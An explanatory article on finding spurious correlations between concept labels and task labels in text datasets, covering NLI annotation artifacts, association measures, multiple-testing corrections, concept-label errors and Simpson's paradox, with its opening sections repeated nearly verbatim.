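# Detecting spurious correlations between concept labels and task labels in text datasets

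## Task labels, concept labels and the shortcuts between them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless online comments. Developers usually build one by collecting texts, labelling each with the correct category, and fitting a statistical model that learns which features of a text predict the label. The model learns whatever features predict well in that collection, including some that have nothing to do with the task.

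Suppose that most of the restaurant reviews in a training set that mention food are positive and most of the others are negative. A model can then score well by treating any mention of food as praise. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the result with a negative review that calls the Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming". The classifier labels the review positive because Thai steak is food. This can happen even if "Thai steak" never appeared in training, because the model can learn the association from other foods, such as salsa and burgers. The example illustrates the problem rather than reporting an observed error, and real effects can be much milder. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews still classified about 97% of food reviews correctly on a test set with equal numbers of positive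 and negative ones.

The task label is the answer the classifier should give. A concept label records whether the text has some other property, such as mentioning food, using a negation or referring to a religious group. A dataset contains a concept-label correlation if a concept label and a task label occur together more or less often than expected by chance, whatever the cause. A spurious correlation is a concept-label correlation that a model should not rely on for the task. Researchers disagree about which correlations qualify. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) counts every correlation between a single simple feature and a label in language understanding as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses in its predictions.

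Published papers use these terms more loosely. Zhou and colleagues include the model's behaviour in their definition of a spurious correlation, so a correlation that misleads no model does not count. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define it by statistics alone, as any attribute that shifts the probability of a label. Read literally, that definition covers the word "wonderful" in a film review as well as the director's name. The usual reference for "shortcut" is Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who apply the word to a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions. They also distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the rule a model learns, and much of what follows depends on that distinction.

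### A dataset of 1,000 reviews

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 restaurant reviews, each with a task label for sentiment and a concept label for food.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Does not mention food | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the reviews that mention food, 80% are positive, compared with 40% of the others. Using only this feature, and labeling reviews that mention food positive and the rest negative, gets 700 of the 1,000 right. Labeling every review positive gets 600 right. Training therefore rewards a model for learning the food rule.

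The majority groups follow the correlation. They are the 400 positive reviews that mention food and the 300 negative reviews that do not. The minority groups go against it. They are the 100 negative reviews that mention food, including the one about the Thai steak, and the 200 positive reviews that do not. The food rule classifies every review in the majority groups correctly and every review in the minority groups incorrectly. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, divide texts the same way, by whether the correlation would help or mislead a classifier. The group names do not refer to how common the concept is, since exactly half of these reviews mention food.

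An ordinary test set will not reveal the problem, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test texts. The test texts therefore have the same 80% and 40% rates, and the food rule scores 70% on them too.

### The 2018 findings

Much of the current interest in such patterns began in 2018 with natural language inference (NLI). An NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task label indicates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Nobody should be able to determine the label without reading the premise.

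Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, without the premises. On SNLI, a large NLI dataset built on image captions, it got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, the more varied successor to SNLI, it got about 53%, compared with 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

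The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Workers tended to write possibly true hypotheses by adding a purpose or cause, and definitely true ones by generalising, for example from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions contributed, because the worked example in the SNLI guidelines turns two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". They called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

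Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases* repeated the experiment with hypotheses from GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b, and classifiers that saw only those hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy.

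## Task labels, concept labels and the shortcuts between them

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews and toxic or harmless for online comments. Developers usually build one by collecting texts, labeling each with the right category, and fitting a statistical model that learns which features of a text predict the label. The model learns whatever features predict well in that collection, including some that have nothing to do with the task.

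Suppose a model is trained on restaurant reviews, and most of those that mention food are positive while most of the others are negative. The model can then score well by labelling any review that mentions food as positive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, illustrate this with a negative review that calls the Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming". The classifier labels it positive because Thai steak is food. The phrase "Thai steak" need not have appeared in training, since the classifier could learn the shortcut from mentions of salsa and burgers. This is an illustration, not a recorded error, and real effects can be much milder. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews still got about 97% of food reviews right on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative ones.

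The task label is the answer that the classifier should give. A concept label records whether the text has some other property, such as mentioning food, using a negation or referring to a religious group. A dataset contains a concept-label correlation if a concept label and a task label occur together more or less often than they would by chance, whatever the cause. A spurious correlation is a concept-label correlation that a model should not rely on for the task. Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) counts every correlation between a single simple feature and a label in language understanding as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses in its predictions.

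Researchers use these terms more loosely. Zhou and colleagues call a correlation spurious only if it misleads a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation by statistics alone, as any attribute that shifts the probability of a label. Read literally, this definition covers both the word "wonderful" in a film review and the name of the director. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They also distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the rule a model learns.

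### A dataset of 1,000 reviews

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 restaurant reviews, each with a task label for sentiment and a concept label for food.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Does not mention food | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the reviews that mention food, 80% are positive, compared with 40% of the others. A rule that labels a review "positive" if it mentions food and "negative" otherwise gets 700 of the 1,000 right, while labeling every review "positive" gets 600 right. The food rule is crude, but its higher accuracy means that training rewards a model for learning it.

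The majority groups are the reviews that follow the correlation, which are the 400 positive reviews that mention food and the 300 negative reviews that do not. The minority groups are the 100 negative reviews that mention food, including the Thai steak review, and the 200 positive reviews that do not. The food rule is right about every review in the majority groups and wrong about every review in the minority groups. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, divide texts in much the same way, by whether the correlation would help or mislead a classifier. "Majority" and "minority" do not refer to how common the concept is, since exactly half of these reviews mention food.

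An ordinary test set will not reveal the problem, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test texts. The test texts therefore show roughly the same 80% and 40%, and the food rule again scores about 70%.

### The 2018 findings

Much of the current interest in such patterns began in 2018 with work on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task label indicates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Nobody should be able to choose the right label reliably without reading the premise.

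In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, without the premises. On SNLI, a large NLI dataset built on image captions, it got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, the more varied successor to SNLI, it got about 53%, compared with 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

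The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Negation is a quick way to make a sentence false, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Workers tended to add a purpose or a cause when the sentence only had to be possibly true, and to generalise when it had to be true, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions contributed, because the worked example in the SNLI guidelines turns two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". They called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

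Hypotheses written by language models contain similar clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a partial remake of SNLI with hypotheses from GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b. Classifiers given only those hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy.

It was less clear what these results meant for full models, which also see the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier had solved and items that it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the solved items and 72.7% on the rest, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But the unsolved items may simply be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a hypothesis-only model got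 right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. The full model could still follow the context despite a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

Recent large language models can exploit cues in NLI datasets but do not need them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) built 368 new NLI items that none of their eight models could have seen, some in the style of MNLI and some without its best-known cues. With every noun deleted, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones, so the cues helped. With the sentences intact, however, the same models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free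 items right. The new set is small, and a single volunteer checked the label for most items, so the contrast between the two styles is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Four questions

The NLI dispute was about whether a model can be assumed to use a shortcut because its dataset permits it. Four questions need separate answers: whether the data contains an association, whether that association is illegitimate for the task, whether a given trained model uses it, and whether the model has stopped using it after any attempted repair.

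Counting shows whether concept labels and task labels are associated, so there is no need to train a model. In the 1,000 reviews, the association is the gap between 80% and 40%.

Co-occurrence counts cannot show whether the association is legitimate, because a spurious association can be stronger than a genuine one. Wang and Culotta point out that "Spielberg" is correlated with positive film reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films are well liked, though the name expresses no praise. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In their film-review classifier, the name of the actor Steven Seagal had a more negative weight than the word "failure".

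A model may not use an association that is present in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava note that in MNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs, but that this alone does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. To find out, they had a language model edit such patterns out of the texts while keeping the correct label, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same task data, used six. On sentiment data they found no pattern that the classifiers exploited, although they searched for surface patterns and not for broad concepts like food.

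Removing one spurious correlation from a dataset can create another. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailment items, so a model could learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

### Why a concept is more than a list of words

A handful of words account for much of the negation artifact, but the concept of food covers many more. In shoe reviews, Zhou and colleagues found the concept of size in words like "small", "sizing" and "9m", and the concept of colour in "camel", "taupe" and "teal". Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In a model trained on the shoe reviews, the words for each concept clustered together. Such clustering would explain how an association that a model learns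 for "burger" can also affect its predictions for "steak".

Deleting the words associated with a concept does not reliably remove the shortcut. For eight concepts in review datasets, Zhou and colleagues masked the ten words most closely tied to each concept and retrained the model. Their measure of how far the concept tilts the model towards one label fell for six of the eight but did not reach zero for any of them. It fell from about 12 points to 8 for music in film reviews, and rose from 1.4 to 5.9 for colour in shoe reviews.

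De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) met the same difficulty with gender in *Bias in Bios*. Their dataset of the same name holds 397,340 online biographies; the task label is one of 28 occupations and the concept is the person's gender. When they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the classifiers stayed about as accurate overall. The gender gaps in how often the classifiers recognised people in the same occupation narrowed but did not close, and they still tended to favour whichever gender dominated the occupation. The remaining text can still reveal gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues compare to a jury hearing a candidate's shoes behind the curtain at an orchestra audition.

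### Where concept labels come from

Most text datasets come with only task labels, so someone has to add the concept labels, for example by asking human annotators. CivilComments is a collection of nearly 2 million comments from news sites, with toxicity as the task label. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released it with human labels on 450,000 comments for the identities each one mentions. They were concerned that toxicity models wrongly associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity. The identity score is the fraction of annotators who saw a mention, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), so turning it into a yes-or-no label requires choosing a cutoff.

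*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), another dataset with human labels, starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowd workers rewrote them with one aspect of the meal changed, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. The labels for food, service, ambiance and noise are positive, negative or unknown. These labels record opinions, and a reviewer's opinion of the food is a fair guide to their overall rating, but the mere mention of food is not. Labeling whether a review mentions an aspect requires merging the positive and negative values.

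A keyword rule is a cheaper way to assign concept labels, and it is the usual method for MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) present in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) mark a pair as containing negation if "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" appears in the hypothesis. By that rule, only 1,521 of their 206,175 training pairs combine negation with entailment. Everyone who applies the rule gets the same labels, but it leaves out "not", so it would miss the sentence Gururangan and colleagues use to illustrate a negated contradiction, about a woman who "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Bias in Bios also uses a rule, which infers gender from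 pronouns and so recognises only two genders.

Language models can label concepts that no keyword list would catch. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about each text twice and kept only the answers on which both runs agreed. On the service label in CEBaB, GPT-3.5 matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among the human annotators. Ravuru and Srivastava combine language models with rule-based labeling. In their method, a language model proposes a pattern and writes it as a line of code, which then labels every text.

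An error rate of about 10% in the concept labels is enough to make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the food label were wrong for a random 10% of the 1,000 reviews, 380 positive and 120 negative reviews would have that label. The share of positive reviews would drop from 80% to 76% among reviews with the label and rise from 40% to 44% among those without it. The smallest group, negative reviews about food, would be affected most, because 30 of the 120 reviews labelled that way would not mention food.

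## Measuring how strongly a concept and a label go together

In the invented set of 1,000 restaurant reviews, 80% of the reviews that mention food are positive, compared with 60% of all reviews. Researchers measure this kind of gap in several ways, and the choice of measure affects which concepts look most suspicious. To see how the measures differ, suppose that 10 of the 1,000 reviews mention a birthday and nine of those 10 are positive.

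| Measure | Calculation for food | Food | Birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share positive, given the concept | 400 ÷ 500 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Odds ratio | (400 × 300) ÷ (100 × 200) | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Phi | (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| PMI, in bits | log₂(0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6)) | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.415 ÷ (−log₂ 0.4) | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Mutual information, in bits | weighted average of the PMI of all four cells | 0.12 | 0.003 |
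| Label agreement | (400 + 300) ÷ 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| z-statistic | (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) | 9.1 | 1.9 |

The share of food reviews that are positive is the easiest figure to read, but it indicates an association only if it differs from the base rate, which is the share of all reviews that are positive. If both were 80%, there would be no association.

The odds ratio compares the odds of a positive review with and without the concept. The odds are 4 to 1 for reviews that mention food and 2 to 3 for the others, so the ratio is 6. Doubling the number of positive reviews in both groups would not change the ratio, which makes it useful for comparing datasets with different proportions of positive texts. But the ratio also doesn't depend on how common the concept is. It is about 6 for both food and birthdays, although only 10 reviews mention a birthday.

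Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. It reflects how common the concept is, but a rare concept can never have a high phi. Even if all 10 birthday reviews were positive, phi would be only 0.08.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. By chance, 30% of the reviews would be both positive and about food (0.5 × 0.6). The actual figure is 40%, so the PMI is log₂(40/30) = 0.415 bits. PMI tends to favour rare events, so birthdays score higher than food. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, works out how large this effect can be. For two events with an odds ratio of 16, PMI is 0.68 bits if each has a probability of 0.5, and 3.64 bits if each has a probability of 0.01. Normalised PMI reduces the effect by dividing PMI by its largest possible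 value for a pair that occurs together that often.

Mutual information averages the PMI of all four cells of the table, weighted by the share of reviews in each. In this dataset, the uncertainty about the task label is 0.97 bits, and knowing whether a review mentions food removes 0.12 bits, or about 13%. Mutual information is never negative, so it does not show whether food goes with praise or with complaint. It also tends to be small for rare concepts, whereas PMI tends to be large. Williams shows this contrast with data on smallpox deaths in Sheffield. Adjusting the table so that half the people were vaccinated and half died, while keeping the same odds ratio, lowers PMI from 2.30 to 0.71 bits and raises mutual information from 0.11 to 0.31 bits.

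Label agreement is the share of texts on which the two labels match, here the positive reviews that mention food and the negative ones that don't. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) uses it to set the strength of the correlation in its experiments. The paper writes it as kappa, but it is not Cohen's kappa, the common measure of agreement between annotators, which would be 0.4 here. The paper gives its range as 0.5 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect one, which holds only if the labels are balanced. Agreement for birthdays is only 0.41, although birthday reviews are positive more often than the rest. And if 90% of reviews mentioned food, 60% were positive and the two had no connection, agreement would still be 0.58.

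These differences can change the outcome of an audit. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) ranked the labels that software had assigned to a large image collection by the difference in their association with "man" and "woman". When they ranked by difference in probability, each of the top 100 labels applied to at least 6,104 images, and the labels most skewed towards women included "Happiness" and "Fashion". When they ranked by PMI, the top 100 labels each applied to between 15 and 10,551 images, and labels such as "Treggings" and "Boho-chic" were near the top. A rare label can get an extreme PMI gap because only one image pairs it with a man. Aka and colleagues preferred normalised PMI, which found both rare and common labels.

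Smoothing is another remedy. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts when they ranked the words in NLI hypotheses by PMI, so that words with only a few occurrences would not dominate. In the much smaller set of reviews, adding 10 to each of the four counts lowers the PMI of birthdays from 0.585 to 0.09 bits, but that of food only from 0.415 to 0.40. The amount to add is a judgement call that can determine the ranking. Publishing the four counts along with any score avoids much of this problem, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

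### How annotators' habits become correlations

None of these measures shows where an association comes from. Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and they propose a simple model of how annotators create these correlations. The model starts from an ideal pool of texts in which each word appears equally often with each label.

Suppose there are two labels, and an annotator draws texts from this pool one at a time. If a text contains "amazing" and is negative, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. Of every 200 texts drawn that contain "amazing", 100 are positive and 100 are negative on average. The annotator keeps all 100 positive texts but only 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive texts among those kept is therefore

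P(positive | "amazing") = 100 ÷ (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r).

Replacement draws follow the same rule, so they do not change the result. With no rejection, the share is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the annotator rejects half of the mismatched texts, and to 1 if the annotator rejects all of them. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of a dataset after human bias has shaped it, and do not claim that people write or select texts this way.

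The number of texts does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data by the same process cannot bring the share back to 0.5. It only reduces the observed share's spread around 1 ÷ (2 − r). With n texts that contain the word, the standard deviation of the observed share is √(1 − r) ÷ ((2 − r)√n). The variance printed in the paper has an extra square, but this error does not affect the test below. Hiring more annotators helps if their biases differ and cancel out, but not if they all share a bias, for example because they read the same instructions.

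The model leads to a test of whether r is zero. If p̂ is the observed share of a label among the n occurrences of a word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n).

The z-statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares. For food, it is 9.1 when p₀ is the base rate of 0.6. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one third for SNLI, which has three labels of about equal size.

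They tested all 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary. At a significance level of 0.01, a single test wrongly flags an unbiased word 1% of the time, so 28,000 tests would flag about 280 words even in a dataset with no bias. To prevent this, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of wrongly flagging even one word at or below 1%, and raises the z-statistic needed to flag a word from about 2.3 to about 5.0.

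The more often a word occurs, the smaller the share of its occurrences that must then have the same label for it to count as biased. The threshold is about 57% for a word with 100 occurrences, about 41% for one with 1,000, and about 36% for one with 10,000, which is less than three percentage points above chance.

A PMI ranking misses many of the frequent words that cross this threshold. When the labels are balanced, PMI depends only on the share p̂. With three labels, a word that occurs 10,000 times and has one label in 36% of cases gets 0.11 bits, while a word that occurs once gets the maximum of 1.58 bits because its share is 100%. Researchers who use PMI therefore discard rare words, but the cutoff is arbitrary. With the z-statistic, Gardner and colleagues found many more biased words than a PMI analysis would suggest. The words "for" and "to" scored highest for the neutral label, and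 "there" scored highest for entailment. The neutral result fits the habit of adding a purpose to make a hypothesis possible but not certain.

They then checked whether such small deviations affect trained models. They grouped words that occurred at least 20 times by the label with which each had its highest z-statistic, and took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words for each label. They gave a trained model each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability the model assigned to the label. A model trained on SNLI assigned the label a higher average probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

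On RTE, another NLI dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to RTE having about one hundredth as much data as SNLI. But they used ALBERT for SNLI and RoBERTa for RTE, which may also have contributed. They acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input for an NLI model. The result shows that the models learned something about individual words, but not how much those words matter in a full sentence.

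*CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) adapts the test to a dataset with uneven labels. Experts judged only about 22% of its roughly 5,000 commonsense statements plausible. If p₀ were 50%, many ordinary words would seem to indicate an implausible statement, so the paper sets p₀ to each label's overall share of the dataset. With a Bonferroni correction and a minimum of 20 occurrences per word, the test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

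Developers can also run the test while building a dataset. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023), in *JAMP*, did this for a Japanese NLI dataset generated from templates. They changed the vocabulary and the templates until almost no word stood out, though one common past-tense form remained slightly above the line. This is easier with templates than with crowd workers, whose wording the developer does not control.

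### Small counts, many tests

The z-statistic relies on an approximation that works well for large counts and poorly for small ones. For the 10 birthday reviews, the z-statistic is 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.6% that chance alone would produce a share this high. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It keeps the totals of the table fixed, at 600 positive reviews and 10 that mention a birthday, and counts all the ways of distributing the 10 mentions among the 1,000 reviews. At least nine of the 10 fall on positive reviews in about 4.6% of these arrangements, so the p-value is 4.6%, nearly twice the probability obtained from the z-statistic.

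A researcher who tests 100 concepts unrelated to the label at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms, so either figure is less convincing than it might be if birthdays were the only concept tested. The Bonferroni correction deals with this, but it is so strict that with thousands of tests it can miss many real associations.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the associations it accepts. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with 2α/m and so on, where m is the number of tests and α is the chosen rate. It finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts the associations with that p-value or a smaller one. Suppose that 10 concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, with the other six above 0.2. With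 α at 0.05, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure accepts four concepts. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every concept, so only one would pass.

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) applies the correction to a word-by-word comparison of research articles that language models scored high or low. It notes that false positives are almost certain without the correction, but that the correction makes false negatives more likely, as do synonyms and words with several meanings. A concept label can recover some of the associations that synonyms hide. If "burger", "salsa" and "steak" each occur in only a few reviews, each word might fail a test alone, but a label for food pools them all.

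The correction also covers only the tests a researcher includes in it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compares words in chatbot answers using smoothed log-odds ratios. It corrects for the number of words within each comparison but not across its nine domains and several models, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive only. The same problem arises when someone tries several definitions of "mentions food" and reports the one that works best.

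Retesting patterns on held-out data further protects against chance findings. Ravuru and Srivastava split their labelled texts into two parts. They run Fisher's test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the first part, and keep only patterns that occur often enough and have a large enough odds ratio. They then retest these patterns on the second part and keep those that pass again. A pattern that stands out among hundreds often does so partly by luck, which is unlikely to repeat. But both parts come from the same collection process, so a pattern caused by a habit all the annotators share will appear in both.

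The strength of an association is also separate from its statistical significance. Suppose there were only 10 reviews instead of 1,000, with four positive and one negative that mention food, and two positive and three negative that do not. The odds ratio would still be 6, but chance would produce a table at least this lopsided 26% of the time. If instead one million reviews mention parking and 60.5% of them are positive, against a base rate of 60%, the z-statistic is 10.2, higher than for food, for a difference of only half a percentage point. In large datasets almost any difference becomes significant, so a list of flagged concepts needs a measure of strength next to each p-value.

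A strong association between a concept and a label also doesn't show that a model uses it. In MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found an odds ratio of 10 between the contradiction label and pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither of their two models relied on this association.

All these tests treat the texts as independent. If one enthusiastic customer wrote 100 of the food reviews, the dataset contains much less evidence than 500 independent reviews would, and the z-statistic of 9.1 is too high.

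### When the concept labels are wrong

Errors in the concept labels that are unrelated to the task label usually weaken the measured association. If the food label is wrong for a random 10% of the reviews, as in the earlier example, the odds ratio falls from 6 to about 4. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same effect in regression, where random error in a predictor makes real relationships harder to detect.

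Annotation errors do much more damage when the concept is rare. An annotator who labels birthdays with 90% accuracy will mark about nine of the 10 real birthday reviews, along with about 99 others. The odds ratio then falls from 6.1 to 1.1, and the association practically disappears.

A researcher who knows the error rate can work backward from the observed count to the true one. If t is the true number of positive reviews that mention food, an annotator with 90% accuracy should give the food label to 0.9t + 0.1(600 − t) positive reviews. Setting this equal to the observed 380 gives t = 400, the correct count. This works only if the error rate is the same for positive and negative reviews.

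Annotation errors that do depend on the task label can create an association where none exists. Suppose that food and sentiment are unrelated, with 300 positive and 200 negative reviews that mention food, and another 300 positive and 200 negative reviews that don't. An annotator finds every mention of food in the positive reviews but misses 20% of those in the negative ones, perhaps because angry customers write more about waiting times and mention the food only in passing. The concept label then covers 300 positive and 160 negative reviews, leaving 300 positive and 240 negative reviews without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5 instead of 1.

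This annotator would look excellent by the usual standards, because the labels are 96% accurate overall and every review labelled as mentioning food does mention it. Collecting 10 times as many reviews would not help, because the odds ratio would stay at 1.5 and the z-statistic would rise from 2.3 to 7.2. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) likewise warns that annotation errors can bias later analysis even when accuracy exceeds 90%.

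*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) documents such errors in real data. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings by whether they offered remote work, and Farahat compared the pay of remote and other jobs. The model almost never labelled a job remote when it was not, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. Most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

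The same lesson applies to task labels, although they are categories and pay is a number. Checking only the texts that received the concept label, as researchers often do, would not have revealed the problem. Farahat recommends also checking a sample of the texts without the label, and hiding the outcome from the people who check. When readers could see the salary, their judgements about remote work changed with pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. Hiding the outcome is harder with reviews, because anyone who reads the text will probably guess the sentiment label even if the researcher withholds it.

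More capable annotation models do not remove the risk. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates that analyses based on a language model's annotations reach the wrong statistical conclusion 50% of the time with small models and 31% of the time with strong ones of at least 70 billion parameters. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for ideology and framing with some models. Missed effects were more common than false ones, so an audit that finds no association between a machine-labelled concept and the task label is weak evidence that none exists.

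### Concepts that occur together

A concept can also seem to predict the task label only because it tends to occur with another concept that does. Suppose some of the 1,000 reviewers mention having been to the restaurant before. Regular customers are mostly satisfied, and they write about food more than others do. The original 1,000 reviews might then divide as follows.

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
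|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier visit, food | 370 | 30 | 92.5% |
| Earlier visit, no food | 74 | 6 | 92.5% |
| No earlier visit, food | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| No earlier visit, no food | 126 | 294 | 30% |

The totals for food are the same as before, with 400 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the overall odds ratio is still 6. But food has no association with the label among reviewers who mention an earlier visit or among those who don't, so an audit that tested only food would have flagged the wrong concept. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this pattern, in which an overall association disappears within each group, Yule's association paradox.

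An association can even reverse. Suppose instead that 450 of the 500 food reviews mention an earlier visit, compared with 50 of the other 500. Among reviews that mention an earlier visit, 387 of the 450 food reviews are positive (86%), compared with 45 of the 50 others (90%). Among reviews that don't, 13 of the 50 food reviews are positive (26%), compared with 155 of the 450 others (34%). Food reviews are less often positive in both groups, yet overall 80% of them are positive, compared with 40% of the others. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) describes as the reversal of an observed association after considering a third variable.

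Dividing the data by another concept in this way, known as stratification, is easy to follow and needs few assumptions, but it becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. Ten yes-or-no concepts produce 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of reviews.

Logistic regression handles more concepts at once. It models the log-odds of a positive review as a sum, with one term for each concept in the text. Each term gives that concept's odds ratio with the other concepts held constant. For the reviews in the table above, the odds ratio is 1 for food and about 29 for an earlier visit. The basic model assumes that food has the same odds ratio whether or not the reviewer has been there before. If that is wrong, the estimate combines two different odds ratios and may describe neither group, so comparing the largest groups directly is also worthwhile.

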